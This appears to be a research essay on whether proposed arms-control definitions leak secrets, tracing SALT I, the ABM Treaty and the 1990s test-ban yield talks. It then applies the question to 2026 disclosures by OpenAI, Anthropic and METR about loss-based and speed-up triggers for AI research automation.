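American and Soviet negotiators argued for years over definitions that could affect their governments' secret weapons programmes. Some of the archives have since opened, so historians can compare what a delegation asked for with what its country was building. If proposed definitions reveal as much as the theory suggests, there should be cases in which one side learned of a programme from the definitions the other proposed.

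The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union held from 1969 to 1972, are a useful case. They produced a five-year Interim Agreement freezing the number of missile launchers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricting defences against missiles. The test-ban talks of the 1990s are closer to a negotiation over AI triggers in one respect, because the five nuclear powers were arguing about a number.

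### The missile that the Soviets wouldn't define

In the last week of SALT, the Americans were still trying to restrain the SS-9, a Soviet intercontinental missile far larger than the American Minuteman. Article II of the Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but it defined neither term. The Soviets could therefore replace their light missiles with much larger ones and still classify them as light.

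President Nixon tried to close the gap when he met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in the Kremlin on 23 May 1972. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nixon proposed that neither the silo nor the missile should grow significantly, and suggested 15% as the limit. Brezhnev agreed in principle, asked whether "significant" might mean 5% or 10%, and wanted to consult colleagues about the number.

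Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, then offered to send the negotiators in Helsinki an instruction covering both silos and missiles. Brezhnev got up to make a phone call. About four minutes later he said he could reach only one person, and asked to leave the Helsinki text, which covered only silos, as it was until the morning.

The agreement left out the limit on missiles but allowed silo dimensions to increase by no more than 10–15%. That still left plenty of room for larger missiles, because a silo that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume, and a new missile could also fill space that the old one had left empty.

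On 26 May, the final day, the American delegation said for the record that it regretted the Soviets' unwillingness to agree on a definition. It added that the United States would consider any missile heavy if it had a significantly greater volume than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviets made clear that they didn't accept this. They had argued throughout that the agreement didn't need a definition, according to a State Department report included in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

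The Soviets were developing a missile that fell into the gap. Development began in 1970 and the missile entered service in 1975, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on Soviet archives. The missile, which NATO called the SS-19, carried six warheads and was larger than the SS-11, the light missile it replaced.

American intelligence may have known about it before the signing. Eavesdroppers in the US embassy in Moscow listened to the radio telephones in Soviet leaders' cars, an operation reportedly codenamed Gamma Guppy. The columnist Jack Anderson exposed the operation in 1971, but the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson reported that the Americans still intercepted a call shortly before the signing in which the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, assured Brezhnev that the new missile would fit into SS-11 silos. The US State Department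 record does not connect this call with the one Brezhnev made on 23 May.

If Richelson was right, the Americans learned far more from one phone call than from months of argument over the word "heavy". The Soviets' refusal showed that they wanted room for a larger missile, or at least didn't want to rule one out. The call also indicated which missile it was, and that somebody had checked it against the draft treaty.

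Brezhnev's behaviour on 23 May is harder to interpret. He seems to have accepted a cap on missile size before anyone told him how it would affect a Soviet programme, and to have backed away after speaking to someone who knew. If so, only his second answer was useful evidence about Soviet missiles. But he may just have been unwilling to settle a technical point when he couldn't consult most of his colleagues.

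The refusal looked much more incriminating seven years later, when David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst, accused the Soviets of deceiving Nixon and Kissinger. *Deception Alleged in First Arms Talks* (Middleton, 1979), in the *New York Times*, summarised his charge that the Soviets were already producing the SS-19 in May 1972 and refused to define "heavy" in order to protect it. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published before the follow-on treaty, SALT II, was signed, argued more broadly that the undefined terms resulted from Soviet strategic interests, not accident or misunderstanding.

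Sullivan was probably right about the motive but seems to have been wrong about the timing. A missile that first flew in 1973 and entered service in 1975 was unlikely to be in production in May 1972. The American statement of 26 May also suggests that the delegation had noticed the gap. Kissinger was less careful in public, telling Congress three weeks after the signing that the agreement had safeguards against any missile larger than the biggest existing light one, although the Soviets had expressly refused to accept that limit.

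The refusal has other possible explanations. Podvig lists another new missile from the same years, the SS-17, which carried four warheads and also replaced the SS-11, so the Soviets might have been protecting either or both. They may also have refused out of habit. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner on the body that handled SALT disputes, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up.

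Suppose, with invented percentages, that American analysts were already 70% sure that a larger light missile was coming, because satellites had photographed new types of silo. If the Soviets would have refused a definition 90% of the time with such a missile and 60% of the time without one, their refusal would have raised the analysts' estimate only to 78%. Analysts did have such evidence in reality. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, which describes Soviet forces as of October 1972, concluded from new silos and activity at test ranges that the missile programmes were entering a new phase.

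When the Soviets began deploying the SS-19, the United States complained but conceded that the missile broke no rule. The two countries defined "heavy" in SALT II in 1979, using a missile's weight at launch and the weight it could carry towards a target. They drew the line just above the SS-19, the heaviest light missile then deployed. By then the Soviets could agree to a precise definition because they had already deployed the missile it might have exposed.

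### Two arguments about submarines

The submarine talks show how a plausible argument can mislead. The Soviets said they wanted more missile submarines than the Americans because they had no forward bases like the US Navy's in Guam and Spain. Brezhnev called this a "territorial disadvantage" at the Kremlin meeting, and Kissinger later gave Congress much the same reason for accepting the higher Soviet limit. But Middleton reported Sullivan's allegation that the Soviets had already developed a submarine missile, the SS-N-8, that could hit most American targets from port. If he was right, a rival that accepted the geographic argument would have underestimated the range of Soviet missiles.

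Brezhnev had his own suspicions about an apparent American concession, an offer not to build three submarines that the agreement would have allowed. He produced a *Washington Post* report that the United States was planning ten large new submarines with 24 missiles each, and told Nixon that he now understood why the president didn't need the three. Kissinger replied that the Soviet ambassador had always known about the programme.

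Brezhnev learned almost nothing from the offer alone. It became evidence only when he compared it with a newspaper, which was the better source.

### Which stage of a weapon to ban

SALT's other major omission was a limit on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to separate targets. The United States began flight tests in August 1968. By June 1969 it had carried out seven on Minuteman missiles and scheduled 21 more for the following year. The Soviets were well behind and hadn't tested a true MIRV.

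Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to stop the competition before either side deployed anything, and warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The White House wanted to keep its lead, and forbade his delegation to raise MIRVs, or even to explore Soviet views on them, at the opening talks in Helsinki in late 1969. The Soviets didn't raise them either. Smith thought they might be waiting for American public opinion to force the subject onto the agenda.

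In April 1970 each side made a proposal. The table compares the proposals with the state of the two programmes, using Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) and the dates in Podvig.

| | Flight testing | Production | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Ban | No ban | Ban |
| Soviet proposal | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| American programme in April 1970 | Nearly finished | Under way | About to begin |
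| Soviet programme in April 1970 | Still to come | Still to come | Four years off |

Each side exempted the stage that would have been most useful to it. Under the American proposal, the United States could have kept making a weapon it had already tested, and would have had a stockpile ready if the agreement collapsed. The Soviets would have had nothing to make, because they couldn't have tested a design. Under the Soviet proposal, Soviet engineers could have caught up on testing while the Americans left their finished design unused.

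An analyst who knew only the two proposals could therefore have guessed correctly which country was ahead. This is the clearest case in SALT of a definition matching a hidden position, though the positions weren't well hidden. Members of Congress were publicly demanding a halt to American MIRV tests, and by June 1969 the CIA had detected the first "footprints" of a Soviet programme.

The American proposal is also poor evidence of what the United States wanted, because the White House designed it to fail. Nixon proposed a ban to satisfy a Congress that favoured one. Kieninger found that Kissinger added inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviets had always rejected, and left out production to make sure they refused. Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought the United States could safely monitor a ban without inspectors. Leaving out production also had an innocent explanation, since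 satellites and radar can follow a missile test but can't see into a factory, so a Soviet analyst would have struggled to tell from the text whether the proposal was sincere.

It is also unclear whether the Americans would have welcomed the inspections they proposed. Officials considering a similar ban in 1964 feared that inspections of re-entry vehicles might reveal details of American warheads, according to an appendix to Coe and Vaynman's study of arms control. Coe and Vaynman also found that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviets would refuse. A state's offer to open its factories may therefore show only that it expects the other side to refuse.

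The American proposal did reveal the White House's opinion of the Soviet programme. As a ploy, a test ban was worth offering only if the Soviets still had a lot of testing to do. Similarly, if A proposes a trigger that would bind a state at level 4 but not one at level 3, B may learn what level A thinks B's laboratories have reached.

The Americans correctly judged that the Soviets were behind, but overestimated how long they would stay behind. In 1969 the US arms control agency expected the Soviets to be able to put eight warheads on their largest missiles by 1978, but the SS-18, a new missile with eight warheads, entered service in 1974. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

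The Soviet request to leave testing unrestricted indicated that the Soviets hadn't finished it, but not how fast they could proceed. In talks about AI research automation, a state's pace would matter more than the stage it had reached. A state that asks to exempt fully automated experiments may be a month or three years from running them, and it might word the exemption the same way in either case.

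The Americans finished their tests in the summer of 1970, before negotiators had agreed on which stage to ban. By then, the Soviets would no longer accept a ban on testing alone. Such a ban would have caught both countries at an early stage in 1968, but two years later it would have frozen an American lead.

### Weapons that neither side would describe

The ABM Treaty had to deal with weapons that didn't exist yet. It limited missile defences partly to give each side less reason to keep adding offensive missiles, as Kissinger told Congress in a briefing quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. In 1972 missile defences consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. A treaty that restricted only these would have become useless if someone had built a laser that could do the same job.

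Both countries were studying such lasers in secret. The American armed services had a high-energy laser research programme. The Soviets had begun a programme called Terra-3 in the 1960s to find out whether lasers could destroy warheads, with a site at the Sary Shagan missile range in Kazakhstan.

In 1971 the United States proposed to stop future kinds of missile defence from getting around the planned Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American negotiators sought to ban the deployment of exotic systems anywhere, but to ban development only of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, because the Pentagon wanted to remain free to develop lasers at fixed sites on land. The White House instructed the negotiators to seek a broad principle and not to invite a detailed discussion of future systems. The Soviets at first objected that it made no sense to limit weapons nobody could define.

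The two sides settled on Agreed Statement D, under which they would discuss specific limits if either country created defences "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. The statement doesn't mention lasers, and neither country had to describe one.

The American wish to exempt fixed sites on land was a clue to the kind of laser the Pentagon had in mind. But the Soviet laser project Terra-3 was also at a fixed site on land, so the Soviets had just as much reason to want the exemption, and the Americans could learn very little from Soviet acceptance of it. The best-known accounts of the talks don't describe either delegation learning about the other's lasers from the drafting.

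Secrecy made the delegates unlikely to expose a laboratory during talks. Their instructions discouraged technical detail, and many of them knew little of it because the Soviet military withheld information about its forces even from Soviet diplomats.

A few deliberately unspecific sentences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty led to an eight-year dispute within the United States, beginning in 1985. The Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based defences, and its lawyer Abraham Sofaer argued that the treaty restricted only the deployment of systems based on new principles, leaving both countries free to develop and test them. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the secret negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that Sofaer was wrong. The Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

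During the 1980s the Pentagon warned that the Soviets might have powerful laser weapons at Sary Shagan, but American visitors in 1989 found equipment far too weak to destroy a warhead. A more detailed discussion of lasers in 1971 might have exposed secrets, but it might also have calmed some exaggerated fears.

Elsewhere in the ABM talks, the side that proposed a definition revealed something about its own intelligence. Shortly before the end of SALT, the Americans gave the Soviets a list of what they believed were both countries' ABM test ranges. It left out Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast, where an older ABM radar already stood. The Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected the list. When the Americans asked about a new radar installed at Kamchatka in 1975, the Soviets could reply that a range had existed there all along.

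The Soviets learned from the list which ranges the Americans recognised, and revealed nothing in return. A state that drafts a list of regulated activities for an AI treaty runs the same risk. If state A proposes a list of automated research tasks and omits one that state B's laboratories carry out every night, B learns that A probably doesn't know about it.

The Americans made a similar disclosure in April 1972, when they explained what they would count as testing a radar "in an ABM mode". One example was a radar that measured a target vehicle as it re-entered the atmosphere. They exempted radars used for range safety and instrumentation. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that a radar from the SA-5 air-defence system was tracking ballistic missiles, and complained. The Soviets denied any violation and pointed out that the treaty allowed radars for range safety and instrumentation.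 The activity stopped soon afterwards, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee report.

The fairly precise definition seems to have worked here. The Americans could raise the matter without explaining how they had detected the radar, and the Soviets could stop the activity without admitting anything. But the exchange also confirmed to the Soviets that the United States could tell what an air-defence radar was doing during a missile test.

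### How small can a nuclear explosion be?

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began negotiating a treaty banning nuclear tests, under a mandate agreed the previous August. The five recognised nuclear powers all said they wanted a comprehensive ban. In private they disagreed about whether it should allow very small explosions, and if so, how small.

Weapons laboratories were particularly interested in hydronuclear experiments, in which engineers set off a bomb's conventional explosives with so little nuclear material in place that the chain reaction releases less energy than the explosives do. These experiments can show whether a bomb is safe against accidents. Somewhat larger explosions can reveal more about whether it would work.

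The figures below are in TNT equivalent and come from later accounts of the talks, which don't all agree. The French figure in particular ranges from 100 to 300 tons. The links to national programmes are partly inferred, and the link for Russia is the least certain.

| State | Limit it favoured | Probable link to its weapons programme | Move to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 pounds (1.8 kg) | Matched its safety standard for accidents; data from over 1,000 tests reduced the need for more | August 1995 |
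| Britain | About 100 pounds (45 kg) | Wanted safety experiments, but had relied on the American test site, which had stopped testing in 1992 | September 1995 |
| Russia | About 10 tons | Had less computing power to replace tests with simulations | April 1996 |
| France | 100–200 tons | Was completing a new warhead and collecting data for simulations | August 1995 |
| China | No known figure; wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions | Had run far fewer tests and was still developing smaller warheads | June 1996, when it gave up the exemption |

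The lowest French figure was more than 50,000 times the American one. The gap reflects what each laboratory hoped to learn. American designers already considered a weapon safe only if an accidental detonation had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 4 pounds. They would have needed explosions of several hundred tons to study the fusion fuel that boosts a modern bomb's first stage.

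Anyone who understood bomb design could therefore infer from the limit a state proposed which experiments it wanted to run. A state that asked for 4 pounds was probably thinking about safety, while one that asked for 200 tons wanted to know more about how its weapons performed. Other states would have struggled to learn this by spying, because the planned network of monitoring stations was meant to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons, and explosions of a few pounds would have been almost impossible to detect from abroad.

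The test-ban talks are therefore the best historical evidence that a proposed threshold can reveal something. But the proposals revealed what laboratories wanted to do, and a government's figure was often a compromise between agencies that wanted different things. Some Pentagon officials favoured a limit of hundreds of tons while American negotiators were defending 4 pounds, so a Russian analyst would have been wrong to take 4 pounds as the considered view of American weapon designers. Outsiders could also learn a great deal without the figures, since seismologists recorded the French and Chinese tests and anyone could count them.

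No yield limit suited all five nuclear-weapon states. The Russians would have gained little from a 4-pound limit. A 200-ton limit would have looked absurd to the countries without nuclear weapons, which had agreed in May 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and expected a test ban in return. Nobody could have verified the difference between 4 pounds and 100 pounds.

In the summer of 1995 the JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without small nuclear tests, and that experiments with yields equivalent to 4 pounds of TNT would be of limited value. France was facing heavy protest over its decision to resume testing in the Pacific, and on 10 August it announced its support for a zero-yield test ban. President Clinton did the same the next day. Britain followed in September, and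 President Yeltsin publicly committed Russia the following April.

Some of these moves were easier because the laboratories had nearly got what they needed. France carried out six more tests before stopping in January 1996, and China tested until the end of July that year. Giving up a threshold can therefore reveal as much as proposing one. If B has demanded an exemption for two years and suddenly drops it, A might ask whether B's laboratories have finished the work the exemption was meant to protect.

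The treaty that opened for signature in September 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The Americans had decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Writing one would have meant describing the permitted and banned experiments to an audience that included countries without the bomb. With the yield limit set at zero, none of the five nuclear powers had to defend a higher figure, and accepting the limit no longer made a state stand out from the others.

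The United States interpreted "zero" as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, but allowing "subcritical" ones, in which the reaction dies out. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in October 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had clearly committed to the same standard. Critics doubted this, partly because the treaty does not spell out that standard, and the Senate rejected the treaty that month.

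The dispute continues. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Russia of conducting tests that produced a nuclear yield. The State Department repeated the charge in 2020 and also raised concerns about Chinese activity. Russia and China denied breaking their commitments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still hasn't come into force, so the inspections it provides for can't be used to settle the dispute. Avoiding a definition in 1996 protected the laboratories' secrets, but it also made the accusation hard to prove or disprove.

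### What the arguments added to the spying

The evidence from the four cases doesn't show any government discovering a secret programme through a dispute over wording. American intelligence had better sources on MIRVs and the SS-19, and the delegates said too little about lasers. Governments probably did learn something from the test-ban figures that they couldn't easily have learned otherwise, but it was about laboratories that everybody knew existed.

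The argument over "heavy" did help to direct attention, because it indicated that the Soviets cared more about the size of the missile than the size of the silo. An intelligence agency with limited staff can use that to decide what to investigate. Definitions seem to give something away most often in this way, by suggesting where to look, and agencies then find the answer with phone taps or satellites.

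A dispute over wording can also reveal information only about the property in dispute. SALT set no limit on missile accuracy, so its definitions did not help the Americans estimate it. American satellites counted Soviet silos accurately, but analysts badly overestimated how precisely the missiles inside could hit a target. For the improved models that the Soviets began testing in 1977, the analysts estimated a typical miss of 220–280 metres, but Podvig found that the Soviets' own figure was 350–400 metres. The error fed American fears of a "window of vulnerability", in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the US land-based missiles. Podvig calculated that the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991, a decade later than the Americans had reported.

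The comparison with AI is most worrying here. A speed-up factor is more like a missile's accuracy than a silo, because outsiders can't photograph it. Negotiators would be discussing the property that is hardest to spy on. Missile engineers had to fly their missiles across a continent in view of foreign radars, but a laboratory can test an automated researcher inside a building. Since spies would start with less information, each hint from the negotiations could add more than it did in 1972.

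On the other hand, hints about AI research automation would go out of date sooner than hints about missiles. The SS-19 took about five years to go from the start of development to deployment in silos, so an inference from May 1972 was still useful in 1974. A state's ability to automate AI research could change between one round of talks and the next.

The historical record may understate the number of leaks. Most of the documents are American, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes how few are available from the Soviet side. Historians therefore know much more about what Washington concluded from Soviet positions than about what Moscow concluded from American ones. In 1951 the CIA expected inspectors to pick up incidental information, such as the state of the economy and the quality of weapons. It judged that the United States would gain relatively more from this because Soviet society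 was so closed, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman collected, although it expected the Soviets to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research. Hints in the talks may also have been worth more to the Americans, since the Soviets could already learn about the United States from its newspapers. An analyst who did work out a secret from a draft would have recorded it in a classified memo, which may still be classified.

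Brezhnev could consult colleagues in his own government before answering Nixon, but a minister negotiating over AI might have to ask a private company, which would have its own reasons to slant its answer.

A limit of zero would also be hard to apply to AI research. The nuclear powers could stop testing and keep the weapons they had, but AI laboratories already rely on AI for a large part of their research, so a limit of zero would force them to abandon their current working methods immediately. Governments would still have to decide whether a program that finishes a researcher's line of code counts as research automation.

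## What did AI companies reveal in 2026 by proposing and measuring limits?

In late 2026, two American AI companies came fairly close to bargaining in public over a trigger for AI research automation, which no two states have done. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits and published internal measurements to support the idea. Anthropic replied twelve days later, questioning the metric and giving measurements of its own. Researchers from METR had meanwhile spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster the company's research had become. Both companies had to decide how much to show their competitors, as a state's delegation would.

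### What OpenAI's loss curve exposed

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a series of limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would commit to stopping at the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, then do the same at a second limit, and so on. Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on log-perplexity because it works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", so nobody would have to settle what share of the research AI does.

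To calculate log-perplexity, researchers give a model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) just before that token appears. They then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

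*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the OpenAI values below. The last column converts each into the fixed probability that would produce the same score.

| | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
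| Range in which OpenAI expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and warned that developers may not be testing for them yet.

Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but said the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Pretraining, the first stage of training, had hardly improved in that time, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress had come from later stages. The chart shows a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further improvement in a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

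A LessWrong user, gw (2026), soon used OpenAI's chart to guess at the company's training schedule, which OpenAI had not published and the chart was not about. In *gw's Shortform*, gw compared the chart with public remarks by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the point where the curve turns downwards. gw estimated that OpenAI had needed five to six months to get from Spud to GPT-6.2 Astra, and concluded that this left room for one or more large training runs of three to four months. gw didn't claim that the guess was certainly right.

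OpenAI withheld how much computing power it used to train each model. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, and OpenAI's competitors presumably would too, because it would show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

### When would the trend reach 0.70?

METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), two days after the proposal. It used OpenAI's data on 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. METR fitted two straight lines to the points, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

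The lowest value that overfeed.news quotes is 0.76. At 0.156 a year, the time needed to reach the top of OpenAI's range is

(0.76 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years,

or between four and five months. Reaching 0.68 would take just over six. Counting from the day OpenAI published, its models would enter the range in April 2027 and leave it at the end of May.

That looks like a usable forecast, and a rival government would be tempted to use it. But the answer depends heavily on the slope:

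| Assumed fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.220 (ten times the earlier rate) | 3 months | 4 months |
| 0.156 (METR's fit) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.088 (four times the earlier rate) | 8 months | 11 months |
| 0.058 (average since GPT-3.5) | 12 months | 17 months |
| 0.022 (the earlier rate) | 33 months | 44 months |

METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on the gap between OpenAI's loss data and other capability measures. The new trend has lasted less than a year and is based on only a few models.

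Progress could be slower than the 2026 slope suggests, because the break may have been a one-off. If gw is right, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. It could catch up this way only once, so the average since GPT-3.5 might be a better guide to later progress, and the range would then be a year or more away. Loss has also fallen in steps before. It dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the same as the distance from 0.76 to 0.68.

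The starting point is also uncertain. If the model that scored 0.76 was already three months old in November, the forecast date is three months earlier. The unreleased model may score below 0.76, which would mean OpenAI was already closer to the range. Some of the curve's shape could also be an artefact. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens after GPT-4.

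Even a correct forecast of the loss might not predict what the models can do. Two indexes that combine many capability tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that skill can improve while loss barely changes. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. A treaty that set its trigger at 0.70 might therefore take effect when capabilities had barely changed, or some months after a dangerous advance.

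### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. He called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution of a kind that laboratories rarely share, and presented the curve as similar data offered in return.

Anthropic may simply have been reciprocating, but it was also under some pressure. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and every other leading developer to publish. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, who had no inside knowledge but strongly suspected that Anthropic had given METR equivalent figures and then redacted them. In disclosure theory, silence protects a company as long as outsiders think it may have nothing to disclose. Few people doubted that Anthropic knew its own loss, and OpenAI had shown with its chart that a company could publish such figures.

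The two companies' values can't be compared because they come from different test data and the companies split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's test data is private code, so competitors can't run their models on it. To see why the splitting matters, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 78 for each. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens would average 0.78, well short of OpenAI's range, while one that splits it into 120 would average 0.65, already beyond the range.

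Davidmanheim objected on this basis, since Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. The adjustment probably is easy, since one could divide by the number of characters instead. But Davidmanheim also complained that others shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair. In a negotiation between states, the side that wanted the adjustment would have to describe something about how its models work to get it.

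The shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their levels. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling. A competitor who knew neither company's methods could conclude from the two charts that OpenAI had stalled in pretraining and Anthropic hadn't.

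Kaplan objected mainly to using loss alone as a limit. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But when Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning, its models became much more capable, by Epoch AI's index and other measures, while their loss hardly changed. A limit on loss would have missed most of that improvement. Ivanov found the same problem in openly available models, with similar results whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture.

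In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily cheat by making a model's perplexity worse while barely hurting the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that doing this deliberately on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought most other plausible metrics were easier to game.

### Does each company prefer the metric that suits it?

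OpenAI wants to limit loss and Anthropic prefers tests of capability, so a suspicious reader could conclude that each company is protecting itself.

If the evidence suggests anything, however, it is that a company trying to avoid a limit would have done better to propose its competitor's metric. OpenAI's loss shows the sharper recent acceleration, so a limit on loss might restrain OpenAI quite soon. Anthropic has been moving faster on Epoch AI's index and has caught up with the frontier, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short LessWrong posts begun in 2024. A limit on capability scores might therefore restrain Anthropic first.

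A different selfish motive does fit. Each company may prefer the measure that makes it look most advanced to customers, investors and job applicants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the loss data the most important thing the company had published in a while. But this motive would support the opposite inference from the first, so an observer who can't tell which one is at work can't infer a company's position from its choice of metric.

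Both companies also have respectable technical reasons. Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression of text, which log-perplexity measures, and someone who believes that would propose the measure whether their company was ahead or behind. Test scores are also known to stop distinguishing between models once the models get good enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was becoming more difficult. Stein-Perlman had raised Kaplan's objection within an hour of Davidmanheim's post, asking whether OpenAI meant to leave all training after pretraining unrestricted. Since an outsider raised it that quickly, a rival can't infer much from a company raising it too.

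OpenAI also didn't propose a specific limit, which would have been the most revealing step. Pachocki expects new capabilities in the 0.68–0.70 range, but he didn't suggest 0.70 or any other number as the limit. Competitors learned a good deal about OpenAI's models, but not the lowest limit OpenAI would accept.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Loss measures how good the models are. METR's study at Anthropic tried to measure the speed-up factor itself, and is the closest thing so far to an inspection of AI research automation.

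The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers also saw employee surveys and results for unreleased models, but didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems.

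They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear right answers, so it may not hold for messier work.

The main evidence was Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

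If a treaty had set its threshold at 2, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below it, even after eleven weeks of access that no rival state is likely to get.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Nostalgebraist doubts that AI accounts for so much. OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, and could be the result of the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic about a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current pace to AI.

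The dispute matters for a trigger because, if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic could pass a speed-up threshold by adopting a competitor's training method, with very little research automation involved.

### What Anthropic redacted, and what got out anyway

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so readers can't settle the argument for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

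Anthropic let an outsider publish its speed-up factor and the factor's trend, but not an explanation of how it achieved the speed-up. It was evidently willing to let competitors know the factor but not the explanation, which is a useful clue to what a laboratory considers secret. Talks between states are most likely to expose the factor and its trend, the same information Anthropic allowed to be published.

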